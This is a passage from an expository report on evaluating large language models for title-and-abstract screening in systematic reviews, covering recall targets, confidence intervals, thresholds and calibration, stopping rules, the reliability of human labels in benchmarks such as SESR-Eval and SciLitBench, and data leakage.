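| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7 | 52.9–97.8% | 0.876 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 3 | 13.7–69.4% | 0.980 |

Gemini 2.0 Flash did better than Mistral Large on these records because it found the same papers with fewer false inclusions. Gemini and GPT-4.1 are harder to compare. GPT-4.1 missed one more relevant paper but correctly excluded nine more irrelevant ones, and a single point doesn't show how many irrelevant records it would have included if its threshold had been low enough to find all eight relevant papers. The models also gave a confidence rating with each verdict, which might have been enough to plot a curve, but the analysis used only the verdicts.

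Some researchers report workload reduction instead, the share of records that a system excludes, (TN + FN)/*N*. It can be calculated from yes/no answers but doesn't penalize missed papers. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Literature Screening*, a review by Sandner, Fontana and colleagues, lists one approach that cut the workload by 99% with a recall of 62%.

### How much eight papers can show

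Finding eight out of eight is a recall of 100%, but it's weak evidence that the system would find 95% of the relevant papers in similar material. If a system finds all *n* relevant papers, the exact 95% confidence interval for its recall starts at

0.025^(1/*n*)

If a system finds all 8 relevant papers in a test, the lower end of the exact 95% confidence interval for its recall is 63%. The study's figure of 67.6% matches the Wilson interval, a common approximation. The system would have to find all of 72 relevant papers to raise the lower end to 95%, and all of 368 to raise it to 99%. These calculations treat the relevant papers as a random sample of those the system will screen later, which is optimistic if they all come from one review.

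The study places Gemini and Mistral above a 95% recall threshold and GPT-4.1 and Claude below it, although it warns that small changes in classification would alter the results. GPT-4.1 and Claude each fell below the threshold because of one missed paper. GPT-4.1 missed a study from Dhaka that the human reviewers had been unsure about and later rejected after reading the full text. Claude's miss was a clear error, because it mistook Serbia for a high-income country that the review didn't cover.

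Such small numbers are common. Of the 23 datasets that Kusa and colleagues describe, 11 contain fewer than 72 relevant records, and only two contain at least 368. Three contain fewer than 20. Kusa points out that 95% recall and 100% recall are the same target for these three, because missing a single relevant record puts recall below 95%.

### Choosing a threshold without the answers

To calculate WSS@95%, an evaluator goes down the ranking until 95% of the relevant papers have appeared, so the evaluator must already know which papers are relevant. This is fair for comparing rankings, but it overstates the work a team would have saved in practice, because the team would have had to choose the cut-off without the labels. *Measuring the impact of screening automation on meta-analyses of diagnostic test accuracy* calls such cut-offs retrospective, as opposed to prospective ones that a team can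 apply during a live review.

Thomas, McDonald and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning reduced workload with minimal risk of missing studies*, show how to avoid the problem. They built a classifier for Cochrane that recognises randomised controlled trials, using an older machine-learning method rather than an LLM. They trained it on 280,620 records, then used a second set of 49,025, including 1,587 trials, to find the threshold at which recall reached 99%. At that threshold, the classifier discarded 58% of the second set and had a precision of about 8%. They then tested it at the same threshold on 44,007 studies from published Cochrane reviews, and it kept 99.5% of them.

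A threshold chosen on one set of records may not work well on another. In the best result that Sandner and colleagues found, an ensemble of two LLaMA-2 models and an older language model reached 97% recall and excluded 72% of the records across 128 reviews. Its developers set the threshold for each review using only the labels from the other 127. Sandner and colleagues note that these reviews were very similar, and suspect that a threshold from more varied reviews would save much less work.

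The 500-record study acknowledges a related weakness. Its researchers revised the prompt after looking at outputs for the same 500 records they used for the final test. They were mostly fixing general faults such as invalid formatting, but a prompt can overfit just as a threshold can.

### What a model means by 0.5

A score is well calibrated if it matches observed frequencies, so that about 80% of the records rated 0.8 are relevant. In *Calibrating Large Language Model Probabilities to Achieve Target Recall*, Abogunrin, Rey Sieiro and Lane found that GPT-4o's raw probabilities were significantly overconfident. They used 20% of the records from a finished review to fit a correction by isotonic regression, which maps raw scores to observed frequencies without reversing their order. They used another 20% to choose a threshold for high recall and tested it on the remaining 60%. On the test records,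 recall was 83% and precision was 56%. This recall is well short of the 95% that most researchers ask for, so a calibrated score and a separate validation set don't guarantee high recall.

A model that ranks records well can still be poorly calibrated and do badly at a fixed threshold such as 0.5. Calibrating its scores with isotonic regression can change its results at that threshold, but has little effect on WSS@95% or TNR@95%, because isotonic regression can create ties but never reverses the order of two records.

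*TiAb Review Plugin* (Kataoka, Banno and colleagues, 2026) describes a free browser extension in which an LLM gives each record a probability of inclusion. The team tested several models on 1,993 records about animal studies of depression, 280 of them relevant, always with a threshold of 0.5 and an instruction to include a record when in doubt. Gemini 3.0 Flash Preview had a recall of 96.1% and a precision of 53.4%. None of the nine models added between May and September 2026 matched that recall. The newest in the same line, Gemini 3.8 Flash, had a recall of 88.9% and a precision of 72.2%.

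When the team lowered the threshold for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 0.05, its recall rose to 97.5% and its precision fell to 38.9%. The model could evidently distinguish most of the relevant papers it had rejected from irrelevant ones, but had given them low probabilities. At any given recall, the newer models were no more precise than Gemini 3.0 Flash Preview. Kataoka and colleagues think the most recent models tend to exclude papers despite the instruction, though they caution that they used one dataset and one prompt. They also chose the 0.05 threshold by looking at the test labels. Upgrading the model while keeping the old threshold could cause a user to miss relevant papers.

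### A fixed threshold on five reviews

Kataoka and colleagues also ran a cleaner test, in which they chose their settings for Gemini 3.0 Flash Preview on the depression records and then applied them, with the threshold still at 0.5, to five reviews behind clinical guidelines on sepsis. The lower limits below are calculated from their counts with the exact method.

| Review | Records | Relevant papers found | Lower limit for recall | Specificity | Precision | Records excluded | WSS@95% |
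|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid therapy | 5,628 | 111 of 113 | 93.8% | 50% | 4% | 49% | 51.3% |
| Blood pressure targets | 3,400 | 17 of 17 | 80.5% | 70% | 2% | 69% | 82.1% |
| Sodium bicarbonate | 1,038 | 15 of 16 | 69.8% | 58% | 3% | 57% | 46.3% |
| Early goal-directed therapy | 4,326 | 72 of 72 | 95.0% | 66% | 5% | 65% | 78.4% |
| Restrictive fluid therapy | 2,253 | 40 of 41 | 87.1% | 90% | 15% | 88% | 89.3% |

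The model missed four of 259 relevant papers, which is a good result for a threshold that nobody had adjusted to these reviews. Only the fourth review has enough relevant papers for its lower limit to reach 95%. The work saved ranged from about half of the records to nearly nine-tenths, and a team would not have known in advance how much to expect.

The blood-pressure review has 17 relevant papers, so 95% recall means finding all 17. The best cut-off, chosen in hindsight, would have done so while excluding about 87% of the records (the WSS of 82.1% plus the 5% baseline). The fixed threshold also found all 17 but excluded only 69%. In the sodium bicarbonate review, the fixed threshold was slightly too strict and missed one of the 16 relevant papers.

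All five reviews concern critical care and have well-defined criteria. The team hasn't yet tested the plugin in a live review.

### 95%, 99% or everything

Most research on automated screening aims for 95% recall. *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis* calls this the general benchmark, on the grounds that a tool should do about as well as human reviewers. A tool that reaches it may do better than one person working alone, since the three people who screened abstracts for Sanghera and colleagues each missed more than a fifth of the eligible papers. Aiming for less than 100% can also save a lot of screening, because the last few relevant papers often have vague or unusual abstracts, and a system may have to let through thousands of irrelevant records to reach them. Other fields can accept even lower recall, and Kusa mentions that 80% is common in e-discovery, the search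 for documents in legal cases.

Thomas and colleagues report that Cochrane's information-retrieval specialists required 99% recall from the trial classifier and put this ahead of any saving in work. The specialists reasoned that because treatment decisions and drug licensing rely on systematic reviews, and reviews can face legal challenge, a review has to be correct and be seen to be correct. Losses from the search and the classifier also add up. If a search finds 98.5% of trials, the classifier keeps 99% of those, and the two miss trials independently, about 97.5% are left before anyone has read a record.

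This 99% comes from a classifier that decides only whether a record reports a randomised trial, a much narrower question than whether the record belongs in a particular review. Thomas and colleagues counted a study as lost only if the classifier rejected every report of it, and they left records with very short abstracts to human screeners. When they gave the classifier those records too, it kept only 93.8% of the studies.

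Sandner and colleagues apply the 99% standard to any tool that replaces human screening. They compared 14 approaches, most of which used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, from 11 papers found in a June 2024 search. Six approaches reached a recall of about 95% or more and reduced workload by 48% to 79%, but none of the 14 consistently reached 99%.

Some evaluations require finding every relevant paper. *Mirror Matching* uses WSS at 100% recall, which is the share of records ranked below the last relevant one. This fits the principle that a systematic review covers all the evidence, and in a review with ten relevant papers, any lower target would mean accepting the loss of at least one. But the score then depends entirely on the lowest-ranked relevant record. A relevant paper with no abstract, or an irrelevant one that a human mislabelled as relevant, may rank near the bottom and reduce the measured saving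 to almost nothing.

The right recall target probably depends on how the tool is used. A filter that runs ahead of thousands of reviews needs very high recall, since even at 99.5% the trial classifier would have lost 224 studies and affected 178 of 4,296 reviews. Thomas and colleagues think the real loss would be smaller because review teams also check reference lists and contact researchers. In a single review where the team does these checks, 95% may be acceptable. *Outcome-based Evaluation of Systematic Review Automation* objects to all such targets because they give every missed paper equal weight. Confirming a recall of 99% also requires 368 relevant papers, even if the system misses none of them, and few benchmark datasets have that many.

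### When to stop reading

In a live review, the team has to choose the cut-off without knowing the recall. The plugin by Kataoka and colleagues has a slider that shows how many records each threshold would include, but not how many relevant papers would be lost. *Computer-assisted screening in systematic evidence synthesis requires robust and well-evaluated stopping criteria* explains that the denominator of recall is the number of relevant papers, which nobody knows until someone has screened every record.

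Some teams stop after a set time, a set share of the records, or a run of irrelevant ones, say 100 in a row. These rules are easy to apply and explain, and for a rapid review with a deadline there may be no alternative, but they don't estimate how many relevant records remain. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen (2020), in *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews*, discuss an early rule of stopping halfway, which worked in the experiment that produced it but gave no reason to expect the same elsewhere. They also criticise a more sophisticated rule designed to reach 95% recall, because its median recall fell below 95% on two of four datasets.

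Their own method is a statistical test. The team reads down the ranking for a while and then samples the unread records at random. It assumes that recall is still below the target and works out the smallest number of relevant papers that would then have to be left. It then calculates how likely the sample would be to contain as few relevant papers as it did. If the probability is under 5%, the team can stop.

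The earlier example shows how much extra reading this takes. After 1,995 records, the team has found 95 relevant papers and has 8,005 records left. If recall were below 95%, at least six relevant papers would remain. To rule that out with 95% confidence, the team would have to read about 3,150 more records at random and find nothing relevant among them. It would then have read just over half of all the records, whereas WSS is calculated as if it could stop after a fifth. With a target of 99%, even one remaining paper would be too many, so the team would have to read about 7,600 of the 8,005 records for the same confidence, which would remove nearly all of the saving in a review of this size.

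Schmidt, Sharma and colleagues (2025) saw a similar drop with real data in *Horizon Scans can be accelerated*. They tested a ranking tool on searches for early signs of new medical technologies, and at 95% recall it could in theory have cut the reading by around 65%. When they added an existing algorithm that uses the data to decide when to stop reading, the reduction was 20%.

*Computer-assisted screening in systematic evidence synthesis* argues that reviewers who stop screening early in a gold-standard review should be able to state their target recall and how confident they are that they reached it. In a rapid review, they may stop for practical reasons but should say so and describe the risk. *Evaluation of semi-automated record screening methods for systematic reviews* reports that researchers still don't agree on a stopping rule and that most ready-to-use tools don't include one. *Artificial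 Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis* found 96 published reviews that had excluded records automatically, 57 of which did not give the rule they had used.

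## How far can the human labels in screening benchmarks be trusted?

Every score so far uses the human decision as the right answer. Benchmark makers take these decisions from finished reviews. The reviewers were trying to answer a research question and had no reason to keep records suitable for testing a model.

### How a finished review becomes a dataset

At its simplest, a screening dataset is a list of the records a search returned, with labels showing which ones the reviewers kept. The first widely used collection, from 2006, covers 15 reviews of drugs. From 2017 to 2019 CLEF, a European forum for comparing search systems, ran a yearly task on technology-assisted reviews and published a collection each year. *CSMED* (Kusa, Mendoza and colleagues, 2023) merged these four collections with five others into a set of 325 reviews, most of them medical. None of the original collections included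 the eligibility criteria, so researchers could not show a model the rules the reviewers had applied. *CSMED* added the criteria for 295 Cochrane reviews.

*SESR-Eval* (Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä, 2025) is a similar collection for software engineering. The team started with 169 sets of online files from published reviews, of which 24 were usable. Eleven were inaccessible, and others gave only partial titles or did not separate the two stages of screening. The team then removed 5,418 records for which it could find no abstract. Of the 34,528 that remained, the original reviewers had included 4,197. The removals were uneven, and one review lost 717 of its 1,741 records. They probably also made the test easier, since a live review has to deal with records that lack abstracts.

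| Collection | Reviews | Field | Average records per review | Average share included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 collection | 15 | Drugs | 1,249 | 7.7% |
| CLEF 2017 | 50 | Diagnostic tests | 5,339 | 4.4% |
| CLEF 2018 | 30 | Diagnostic tests | 7,283 | 4.7% |
| CLEF 2019 | 49 | Mixed medical | 2,659 | 8.9% |
| SESR-Eval | 24 | Software engineering | 1,439 | 34% |

The last row is calculated from the published counts. SESR-Eval's average inclusion rate of 34% gives every review equal weight. When all the records are pooled, the rate is 12%, because the largest reviews include only a small share of their records. Some of the smaller reviews include more than half, which is strange for raw search results and suggests that somebody had already filtered the list.

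Many tests of LLMs have used far less data. Li, Sun and Tan found that GPT-4's accuracy was consistently in the high nineties on records from SYNERGY, another open collection of finished reviews. According to Huotala and colleagues, that study used only 505 records from three reviews.

SESR-Eval takes its exclusions from the reviewers' files. Other researchers infer them by repeating the original search and counting every result that is missing from the published review as an exclusion. Sanghera and colleagues did this for their 119,695 Cochrane records. But databases change, so the new results differ from those the reviewers saw. An inferred exclusion also doesn't show whether the reviewers rejected the record on its abstract, rejected it after reading the full text, or never saw it.

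### First-stage labels and final labels

Reviewers screen records by title and abstract, then decide again on those that pass, and a benchmark can use either decision as its label. Wang and colleagues studied 25 reviews from one American centre, covering 139,467 records. On average, 18.07% of the records passed title-and-abstract screening and 5.48% were included in the finished review.

At these rates, a search that returned 1,000 records would have about 181 pass the first stage and 55 end up in the review. A system that copied the first-stage decisions exactly would have perfect recall and precision against the first-stage labels. Against the final labels, its recall would still be 100%, but its precision would fall to 30%. A system that picked only the 55 final studies would match the final labels perfectly but have 30% recall against the first-stage labels.

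First-stage labels are fairer for comparing a model with a person who had only the abstract, but final labels better show whether the review would have lost evidence. GPT-4.1 excluded the study from Dhaka, which the reviewers first kept and later rejected, so its decision is an error under first-stage labels and correct under final labels.

Reviewers also tend to keep a record when they are unsure. At the centre that Wang and colleagues studied, a record went to full-text review if either of two reviewers wanted it. First-stage labels therefore mark many papers for inclusion that don't meet the criteria, and a model that applies the criteria strictly will appear to lose evidence when it rejects them.

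The same issue affects the best-known figure for human error. Wang and colleagues report an error rate of 10.76%, counting as an error any first-stage decision by one reviewer that differs from the final list. This figure, sometimes read as the rate at which screeners get things wrong, therefore includes cases where a reviewer sensibly passes an unclear abstract and the full text later rules the paper out. Studies on the final list account for 5.48% of all decisions, and at least one of the two reviewers must have included each study, so wrong exclusions make up at most half of that, or 2.74% of all decisions. The other errors, which make up at least 8% of all decisions and about three-quarters of the errors, must be inclusions that the full text overturned.

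The study also can't detect a relevant paper that both reviewers rejected, because nobody looked at it again. Benchmarks also label such papers irrelevant, so when a model correctly includes one, they count it as a false positive.

### Nine models on 24 software-engineering reviews

Huotala and colleagues gave nine models the title and abstract of every record, together with the review's criteria but no worked examples. The models answered with a yes or no, a probability and a rating from 1 to 7. These are the yes-or-no results, from 2025:

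| Model | Accuracy, all records | Precision, all records | Recall, all records | Accuracy, average of 24 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.73 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.72 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| o3-mini | 0.86 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
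| GPT-4.1 | 0.83 | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.13 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.34 |

Ministral 8B included almost every paper. The seven larger models had nearly the same accuracy with each review weighted equally, but accuracy averaged over the nine models ranged from 0.34 to 0.85 across reviews. Huotala and colleagues concluded that the choice of review matters more than the choice of model, provided the model is large enough.

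They tested this with a logistic regression that predicts whether a decision will be correct. The other six larger models had 0.54 to 0.94 times the odds of a correct decision that GPT-4.1 mini had. The odds varied more between reviews, ranging from 0.04 to 0.83 times those for the easiest review.

But a regression on correct decisions has the same weakness as accuracy. The models rejected most records, so they were bound to do well in reviews where the humans had also rejected most records. In the two reviews with the worst odds, the humans had included 86% and 100% of records. Recall doesn't depend on prevalence in this way. In a later analysis of the same records with the seven larger models and two newer ones, recall still varied more across reviews (15% to 82%) than across models (38% to 66%). The conclusion therefore holds, although the regression overstates it.

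Two of the reviews contain no excluded records, so precision is always 100% and a program that includes everything gets a perfect score. One of them was the only review in which the models reached the team's target of 95% recall at 50% precision, and Huotala and colleagues treated it as an outlier. In the other, the nine models in the later analysis rejected 74% of the papers, even though the reviewers had kept every paper. This result is hard to interpret without knowing how the list of papers was compiled.

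### The October 2026 follow-up

In October 2026 Huotala and colleagues published results for eight newer models, four of them American (Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 Beta) and four Chinese (Qwen 3.6 Plus, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and GLM 5.1). The team ran only Qwen and DeepSeek on the full dataset, because running the other six would have cost an estimated $6,500. It tested all eight on SESR-Eval-Mini, a sample of 1,726 records. The table compares their results on this sample with those of the seven larger models from the first study.

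| Average on SESR-Eval-Mini | Seven older models | Eight newer models |
|---|---|---|
| MCC, average of 24 reviews | 0.347 | 0.365 |
| MCC, all records together | 0.433 | 0.412 |
| Precision, all records together | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Recall, all records together | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Lost evidence, all records together | 49% | 59% |

The newer models did slightly better when every review counts equally and slightly worse when every record does. They differed more clearly in strictness, with higher precision and lower recall than the older models. Kataoka and colleagues saw the same tendency in recent Gemini models. Claude Opus 4.7 had the best MCC under either weighting, but it missed 221 relevant records, while GPT-4o, from 2024, missed 128.

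An increase of 0.018 in average MCC is also very small for a sample of this size, because the 95% interval for each model's average is between 0.11 and 0.14 wide. The average counts the two reviews without exclusions as zeros, although MCC is undefined for them. Leaving them out would raise the two averages to about 0.38 and 0.40, with almost the same gap.

Some of the review scores are fragile because the sampling method leaves those reviews with hardly any relevant records. The number of records taken from each review is proportional to the square root of the review's size, so the largest review contributes 225 of its 9,695 records and the smallest 19 of its 69. This keeps small reviews represented, but it raises the share of relevant records from 12% to 21%, because small reviews have a higher proportion of them. A review of research on code comments has only one relevant record in the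 sample, and all 15 models found it, for a recall of 100% and an MCC of 0.73. On all 2,079 records from that review, the nine models tested had a recall of 27% and an MCC of 0.27. If a model had missed that one record in the sample, its average MCC over the 24 reviews would have dropped by about 0.03, which is more than the difference between the two generations.

Merged collections have a similar problem with averages. In the expanded version of CSMeD, the average review includes 20.5% of its documents, but only 2.7% of all 730,236 documents are included. Averaging scores over reviews therefore measures performance on a quite different screening task from scoring all the documents together.

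### Models that agree with each other

The follow-up also measured how often the models agreed, using Gwet's AC1, a statistic that corrects for chance agreement and copes better than the more familiar Cohen's kappa when one answer is much more common:

AC1 = (*p*ₐ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₐ is the share of records on which two models agree and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The average over all pairs of nine models (the seven older ones and two of the newer ones) was 0.864 on the full dataset and 0.830 on the sample.

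An AC1 of 0.830 on the sample corresponds to agreement on roughly 88% of the records. Given the models' average recall and specificity, they would have agreed on only about 75% if their mistakes had been independent. So the models tend to make mistakes on the same records, which limits what a team can gain by combining their votes. This overlap doesn't show what caused the mistakes, because the models would also agree with each other against the label if the label were wrong or the abstract misled every reader.

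Agreement on individual criteria varied more. AC1 was at least 0.911 for rules about the paper's language, but 0.065 for a rule that excluded papers mainly about hardware or internet-of-things products.

Huotala and colleagues then tried to improve the criteria of seven reviews with low accuracy or low agreement. They spelled out abbreviations, split compound rules, turned negative rules into positive ones, added definitions from the reviews, and dropped rules that can't be checked from an abstract, such as the year of publication. The eight models' average recall rose from 12% to 17%, so they still missed 83% of the relevant records on average, and average MCC fell from 0.12 to 0.11. DeepSeek V4 Pro gained the most, missing 21 fewer relevant records.

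They regard one of the changes as clear evidence for splitting compound rules. The original rule excluded duplicates, papers not in English, papers without peer review, and papers that described prototypes without discussing method. Agreement on the language requirement was perfect once it became a separate rule. But AC1 for the part about method was 0.416, compared with 0.475 for the original rule, so splitting the rule did not make the difficult part easier.

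The choice of reviews may matter more than the wording of the criteria. Based on the published percentages, about 90 of the 107 relevant records in this experiment come from three reviews, in which human reviewers included 72% to 100% of all records. If those records had already been filtered, or if the labels reflect something other than a reading of the abstract, better-worded criteria could not have helped much. The experiment is also weak evidence about ordinary reviews, because most of its relevant records come from these three.

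### How often human screeners are wrong

*Text mining to support abstract screening for knowledge syntheses* collected three earlier measurements of individual screeners, whose sensitivity ranged from 47% to 90% and specificity from 73% to 100%. The studies covered different topics, and their screeners ranged from four experienced reviewers to 58 students. Pairs of reviewers missed far fewer eligible studies, an estimated 0% to 1%.

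It therefore matters how many people decided each label, and Cochrane doesn't require two at the first stage. *Enhancing the quality of systematic reviews and meta-analyses* discusses a compromise in which two people screen only part of the list. If both screen the same 500 of 1,000 records and agree on 90% of them, the 500 that only one person reads could include another 50 on which two people would disagree. Some of those may be eligible papers that nobody will reconsider.

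Wrong labels limit the score that even a perfect system can reach. Suppose reviewers mark 50 of 1,000 records as relevant, but 10 of those don't meet the criteria, and the reviewers have also overlooked 5 that do. A system that made no mistakes would include 45 records. Measured against the reviewers' labels, it would have a recall of 80% and a precision of 89%, so it would fail a 95% recall target because of the reviewers' errors.

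### When experts look again

The more direct way to check labels is to go back to the records on which the model and the humans disagree. In 2019, *Assessing the accuracy of machine-assisted abstract screening with DistillerAI* tested a screening tool from before LLMs and found that it disagreed with the human screeners on 8% of abstracts. A second person settled each conflict and mostly upheld the human decision. However, DistillerAI missed many relevant abstracts, rating only 2% as relevant when the original review had included 10%.

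*Analysis of article screening and data extraction performance* compared a newer AI platform with human reviewers on 160 abstracts in 2025. The humans had disagreed on 22 of the abstracts, and a third person decided those. Measured against the final labels, the platform made 6 errors on the disputed abstracts (27%) and 23 on the other 138 (17%). The disputed abstracts were a bit harder for the platform, but most of its errors were on abstracts where the humans had agreed.

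In *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening*, Mäntylä, Matsubara and colleagues (2026) had people and LLMs screen 1,044 records for six software-engineering reviews, then sorted all 108 disagreements by cause. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini in every review and Claude Haiku 4.5 in one. The counts below come from the study's table, which differs slightly from its text.

| Cause of the disagreement | Cases |
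|---|---|
| The model misjudged the paper's topic | 36 |
| The topic was related but not the paper's main focus | 23 |
| A key term had no clear boundary | 19 |
| The abstract left out necessary information | 13 |
| The model gave too much weight to a keyword | 8 |
| Human error | 5 |
| The criteria were combined wrongly | 4 |

Some model errors are clear. One model included a paper about managing type 1 diabetes in a review of women in open-source software because the paper mentioned open-source software for insulin delivery. Others are closer to differences of opinion. A model excluded a study at Volvo Trucks from a review of the software industry, but the researcher counted any company that develops software as part of that industry. In a review of how experts estimate the effort that software projects need, a model rejected a paper on effort estimation whose abstract didn't mention expert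 judgement, while the humans had kept it to be safe.

In the software-industry review, Gemini 2.5 Flash treated almost any claim of relevance to industry as proof that the study had taken place there. Elsewhere, Mäntylä and colleagues included a paper if either model did. That rule would have included 228 of the 445 papers in this review, compared with the human's 33. For this review, the team instead required all three models to agree, so the 108 disagreements leave out most of these false positives.

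Human error explains only 5 of the 108 disagreements, but that count is best read as a minimum. The people who judged the disagreements knew which decision was theirs, and in two of the six reviews, which account for 37 of the disagreements, a single researcher had both set the labels and judged the disagreements. No one checked the records on which the humans and the models agreed, where both could have been wrong.

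### Which explanation fits SESR-Eval?

Huotala and colleagues accept that some of their labels are wrong, but think it highly unlikely that this alone explains the low scores. As evidence that the models' mistakes are real, they cite the study by Mäntylä and colleagues, which shares two authors with their own. The table supports them, since in 67 of the 108 cases the cause was how the model read the topic, the focus or a keyword. Wrong labels would have to be far more common than any of these studies suggests to explain the loss of half the relevant papers. They might be that common in the few reviews that include nearly everything, but probably not in the others.

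Another 32 cases, about 30%, came from unclear terms or missing information. SESR-Eval should have more of these, because Huotala and colleagues kept criteria that can't be judged from an abstract, reasoning that removing them would bias the test. A model that requires every inclusion criterion to be met will reject a paper if it can't confirm one, while a human reviewer would probably let the paper through and check later.

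The evidence for a real limit on what LLMs can do is weaker. Huotala and colleagues write that progress "has largely stalled", but they ran six of the eight newer models at low reasoning effort, gave none of them examples, and took their yes-or-no answers without adjusting a threshold. They describe the low-effort results as a lower bound. Results from medicine also count against a general limit. In the sepsis reviews that Kataoka and colleagues used, Gemini 3.0 Flash Preview missed fewer than 2% of the relevant papers, although it let through many irrelevant ones and the criteria were well defined. Performance may have stalled only for one kind of prompt on one set of 24 reviews.

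A blind re-screening could separate most of these explanations. Researchers would take the records where nearly all the models contradict the label, mix them with undisputed ones, and give them to specialists who can't see any earlier decision. The specialists would judge each record from the abstract alone and then from the full text. If they agreed with the label both times, the models would be making the same mistake. If they agreed with the models both times, the label would be wrong. If they disagreed with each other over the abstract but not over the full text, the problem would be the abstract. If they still disagreed after reading the full text, the problem would be the criterion.

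To show that the models have a real limit, several teams would have to try better prompts, higher reasoning effort and tuned thresholds, and the models would still have to score below new human screeners working from the same abstracts and criteria. Without that human comparison, nobody knows what score is possible on SESR-Eval.

### When the answers are already published

A published review lists the studies it included, which reveals the labels. If a model was trained on the review, it may recognise a record as one of those studies without applying the criteria. A system that can search the web may find the review during the test. All the collections described here are open to this data leakage because they come from published reviews.

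Leakage can also occur between the parts of a dataset. Kusa and colleagues found three reviews in both the training and test sets of the CLEF 2019 collection, about 6% of the test set. At least 11 reviews appear more than once in the collections they merged, so a model trained on one collection may be tested on the same reviews in another. They removed the duplicates, chose not to define a test set for the merged data, and recommended that someone build a new one.

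The reviews in SESR-Eval date from 2017 to 2023, before any of the models in the table came out, and the dataset has been public since October 2025. Huotala and colleagues think leakage of the reviews into training data is unlikely to have affected the results, because newer models barely improved. That is reasonable, since a model that had memorized the included papers should find more than half of them. But a low average doesn't rule out leakage in individual reviews, and few developers disclose their training data.

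The usual remedy is to test a model on reviews published after its training data ends. For their full-text benchmark, CSMeD-FT, Kusa and colleagues reserved the 29 newest Cochrane reviews, published between June 2022 and May 2023, for testing. Models now in use may well have seen those reviews. Such a test set has to be replaced regularly, and each replacement starts with few reviews and few relevant papers, which makes recall hard to measure. New reviews can also repeat old labels, because Cochrane updates its reviews, and an update can include many of the same studies as an earlier version that the model has seen.

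Mäntylä and colleagues avoided this problem in one of their six reviews by updating an earlier review of time pressure in software engineering. They repeated its search, kept only the 137 papers that had appeared since, and screened them by hand, so no published review contained the answers. This approach takes human screening time, and the resulting set is small, with only 15 papers that the humans included.

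Kusa and colleagues propose going further and recording a model's predictions as soon as a review team publishes its protocol, before the team has made any decisions. The labels would come from the finished review. This would prevent leakage from that review, but not from earlier reviews of the same question, and it wouldn't make the labels more accurate. It would also be slow, because systematic reviews take an average of 67 weeks to complete, according to a figure cited in the follow-up to SESR-Eval. By then, newer models will probably have replaced the one tested.

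## Does a good screening score predict a sound finished review?

Recall measures the share of relevant papers that a screener keeps. The finished review also depends on whether the team can obtain those papers, read them correctly, judge their weaknesses and combine their results. Zabaleta and Lin built SciLitBench to test title-and-abstract screening, full-text screening and data extraction on the same literature. That literature comes from their own review of how researchers use AI to automate literature reviews.

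### How SciLitBench got its labels

The researchers first labelled 2,000 of the 42,981 records by hand and found 52 relevant ones. They tested 22 open-weight models from six families on 1,800 of the labelled records, then picked the combination of models with the highest precision among those that missed no relevant records. They ran this combination on the other 40,981 records. It included 4,165, and the researchers confirmed 1,767 of these after checking them all by hand. The 36,816 records it rejected count as exclusions in the benchmark, although nobody has read most of them.

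As a check, the researchers read 500 of these exclusions and found two relevant papers. At that rate, the combination missed about 147 relevant papers, and its recall on the 40,981 records was about 92%, not 100%. This estimate is rough, since two in 500 is consistent with anywhere from about 18 to 530 missed papers. The perfect score came from a test with at most 52 relevant papers, so the lower limit for recall was only 93%. Relevant papers were also less common in the first 2,000 records (2.6%) than in the rest (at least 4.3%).

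Zabaleta and Lin relabelled 250 records after 8 to 12 weeks and agreed with their earlier decisions on 99.6% of them. That is good evidence of consistency, but no independent second annotator covered all the fields, so it's unclear how often another expert would have decided differently.

### Criteria, votes and thresholds

Each model screened the records with three prompts. The first asked only whether the paper uses AI to automate any part of a scientific review, the second added inclusion criteria, and the third added both inclusion and exclusion criteria. Average F2 rose by 17.0% with the inclusion criteria and by 28.8% with both.

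The larger absolute gain is from about 0.37 to 0.48, and most of it came from models that scored poorly when given only the question. Llama 3.3 70B went from 0.25 to 0.79, the best score of any single model. Of the seven models that already scored above 0.6 without criteria, three improved by about 0.01 and four got worse.

Voting helped less, raising F2 from 0.786 for the best single model to 0.808. The researchers pooled the five best combinations of model and prompt, and included a record if at least three voted for it. To avoid missing relevant records, they added a second pool of ten combinations with high recall, and included a record if it got three votes in the first pool or four in the second. They used this two-pool system for the rest of the review, even though F2 was their main metric and other systems scored higher than its 0.65 or so.

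They also report what a team would gain by accepting slightly lower recall:

| Minimum recall | Precision | Reduction in records to read |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.275 | about 90% |
| 0.98 | 0.411 | 93.7% |
| 0.95 | 0.450 | 94.3% |

With so few relevant papers in the test, a minimum of 0.98 allows at most one miss, and a minimum of 0.95 allows at most two. The large improvement in precision between the first two rows therefore depends on a single paper. The researchers also chose the pools and thresholds using the same records on which they measured these figures, so the figures are probably better than they would be on new records.

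### From full texts to extracted data

In full-text screening, Llama 3.3 70B found every eligible paper in the test, with a precision of 0.910 and an F2 of 0.981. But 172 of the 200 hand-labelled test papers were eligible, so including all 200 would have given a precision of 0.86 and an F2 of about 0.97. Of the other 812 papers, the model excluded only 27, and the researchers had to remove another 57 themselves.

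Some of the improvements at this stage are also hard to interpret. Giving the models example decisions with a researcher's reasons, rather than the decisions alone, raised average F2 by 15%, from 0.551 to 0.633. A program that included every paper would still score far higher. The models' average was low partly because those that were too small or had too short a context window often gave no usable answer.

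The researchers then annotated six fields in each of the 888 included papers, which produced 16,777 pieces of data, and asked the 22 models to extract the same fields.

| Field | Measure | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Year of publication | Accuracy | 0.97 |
| Research domain | Jaccard overlap | 0.70 |
| Stage of review automated | Jaccard overlap | 0.61 |
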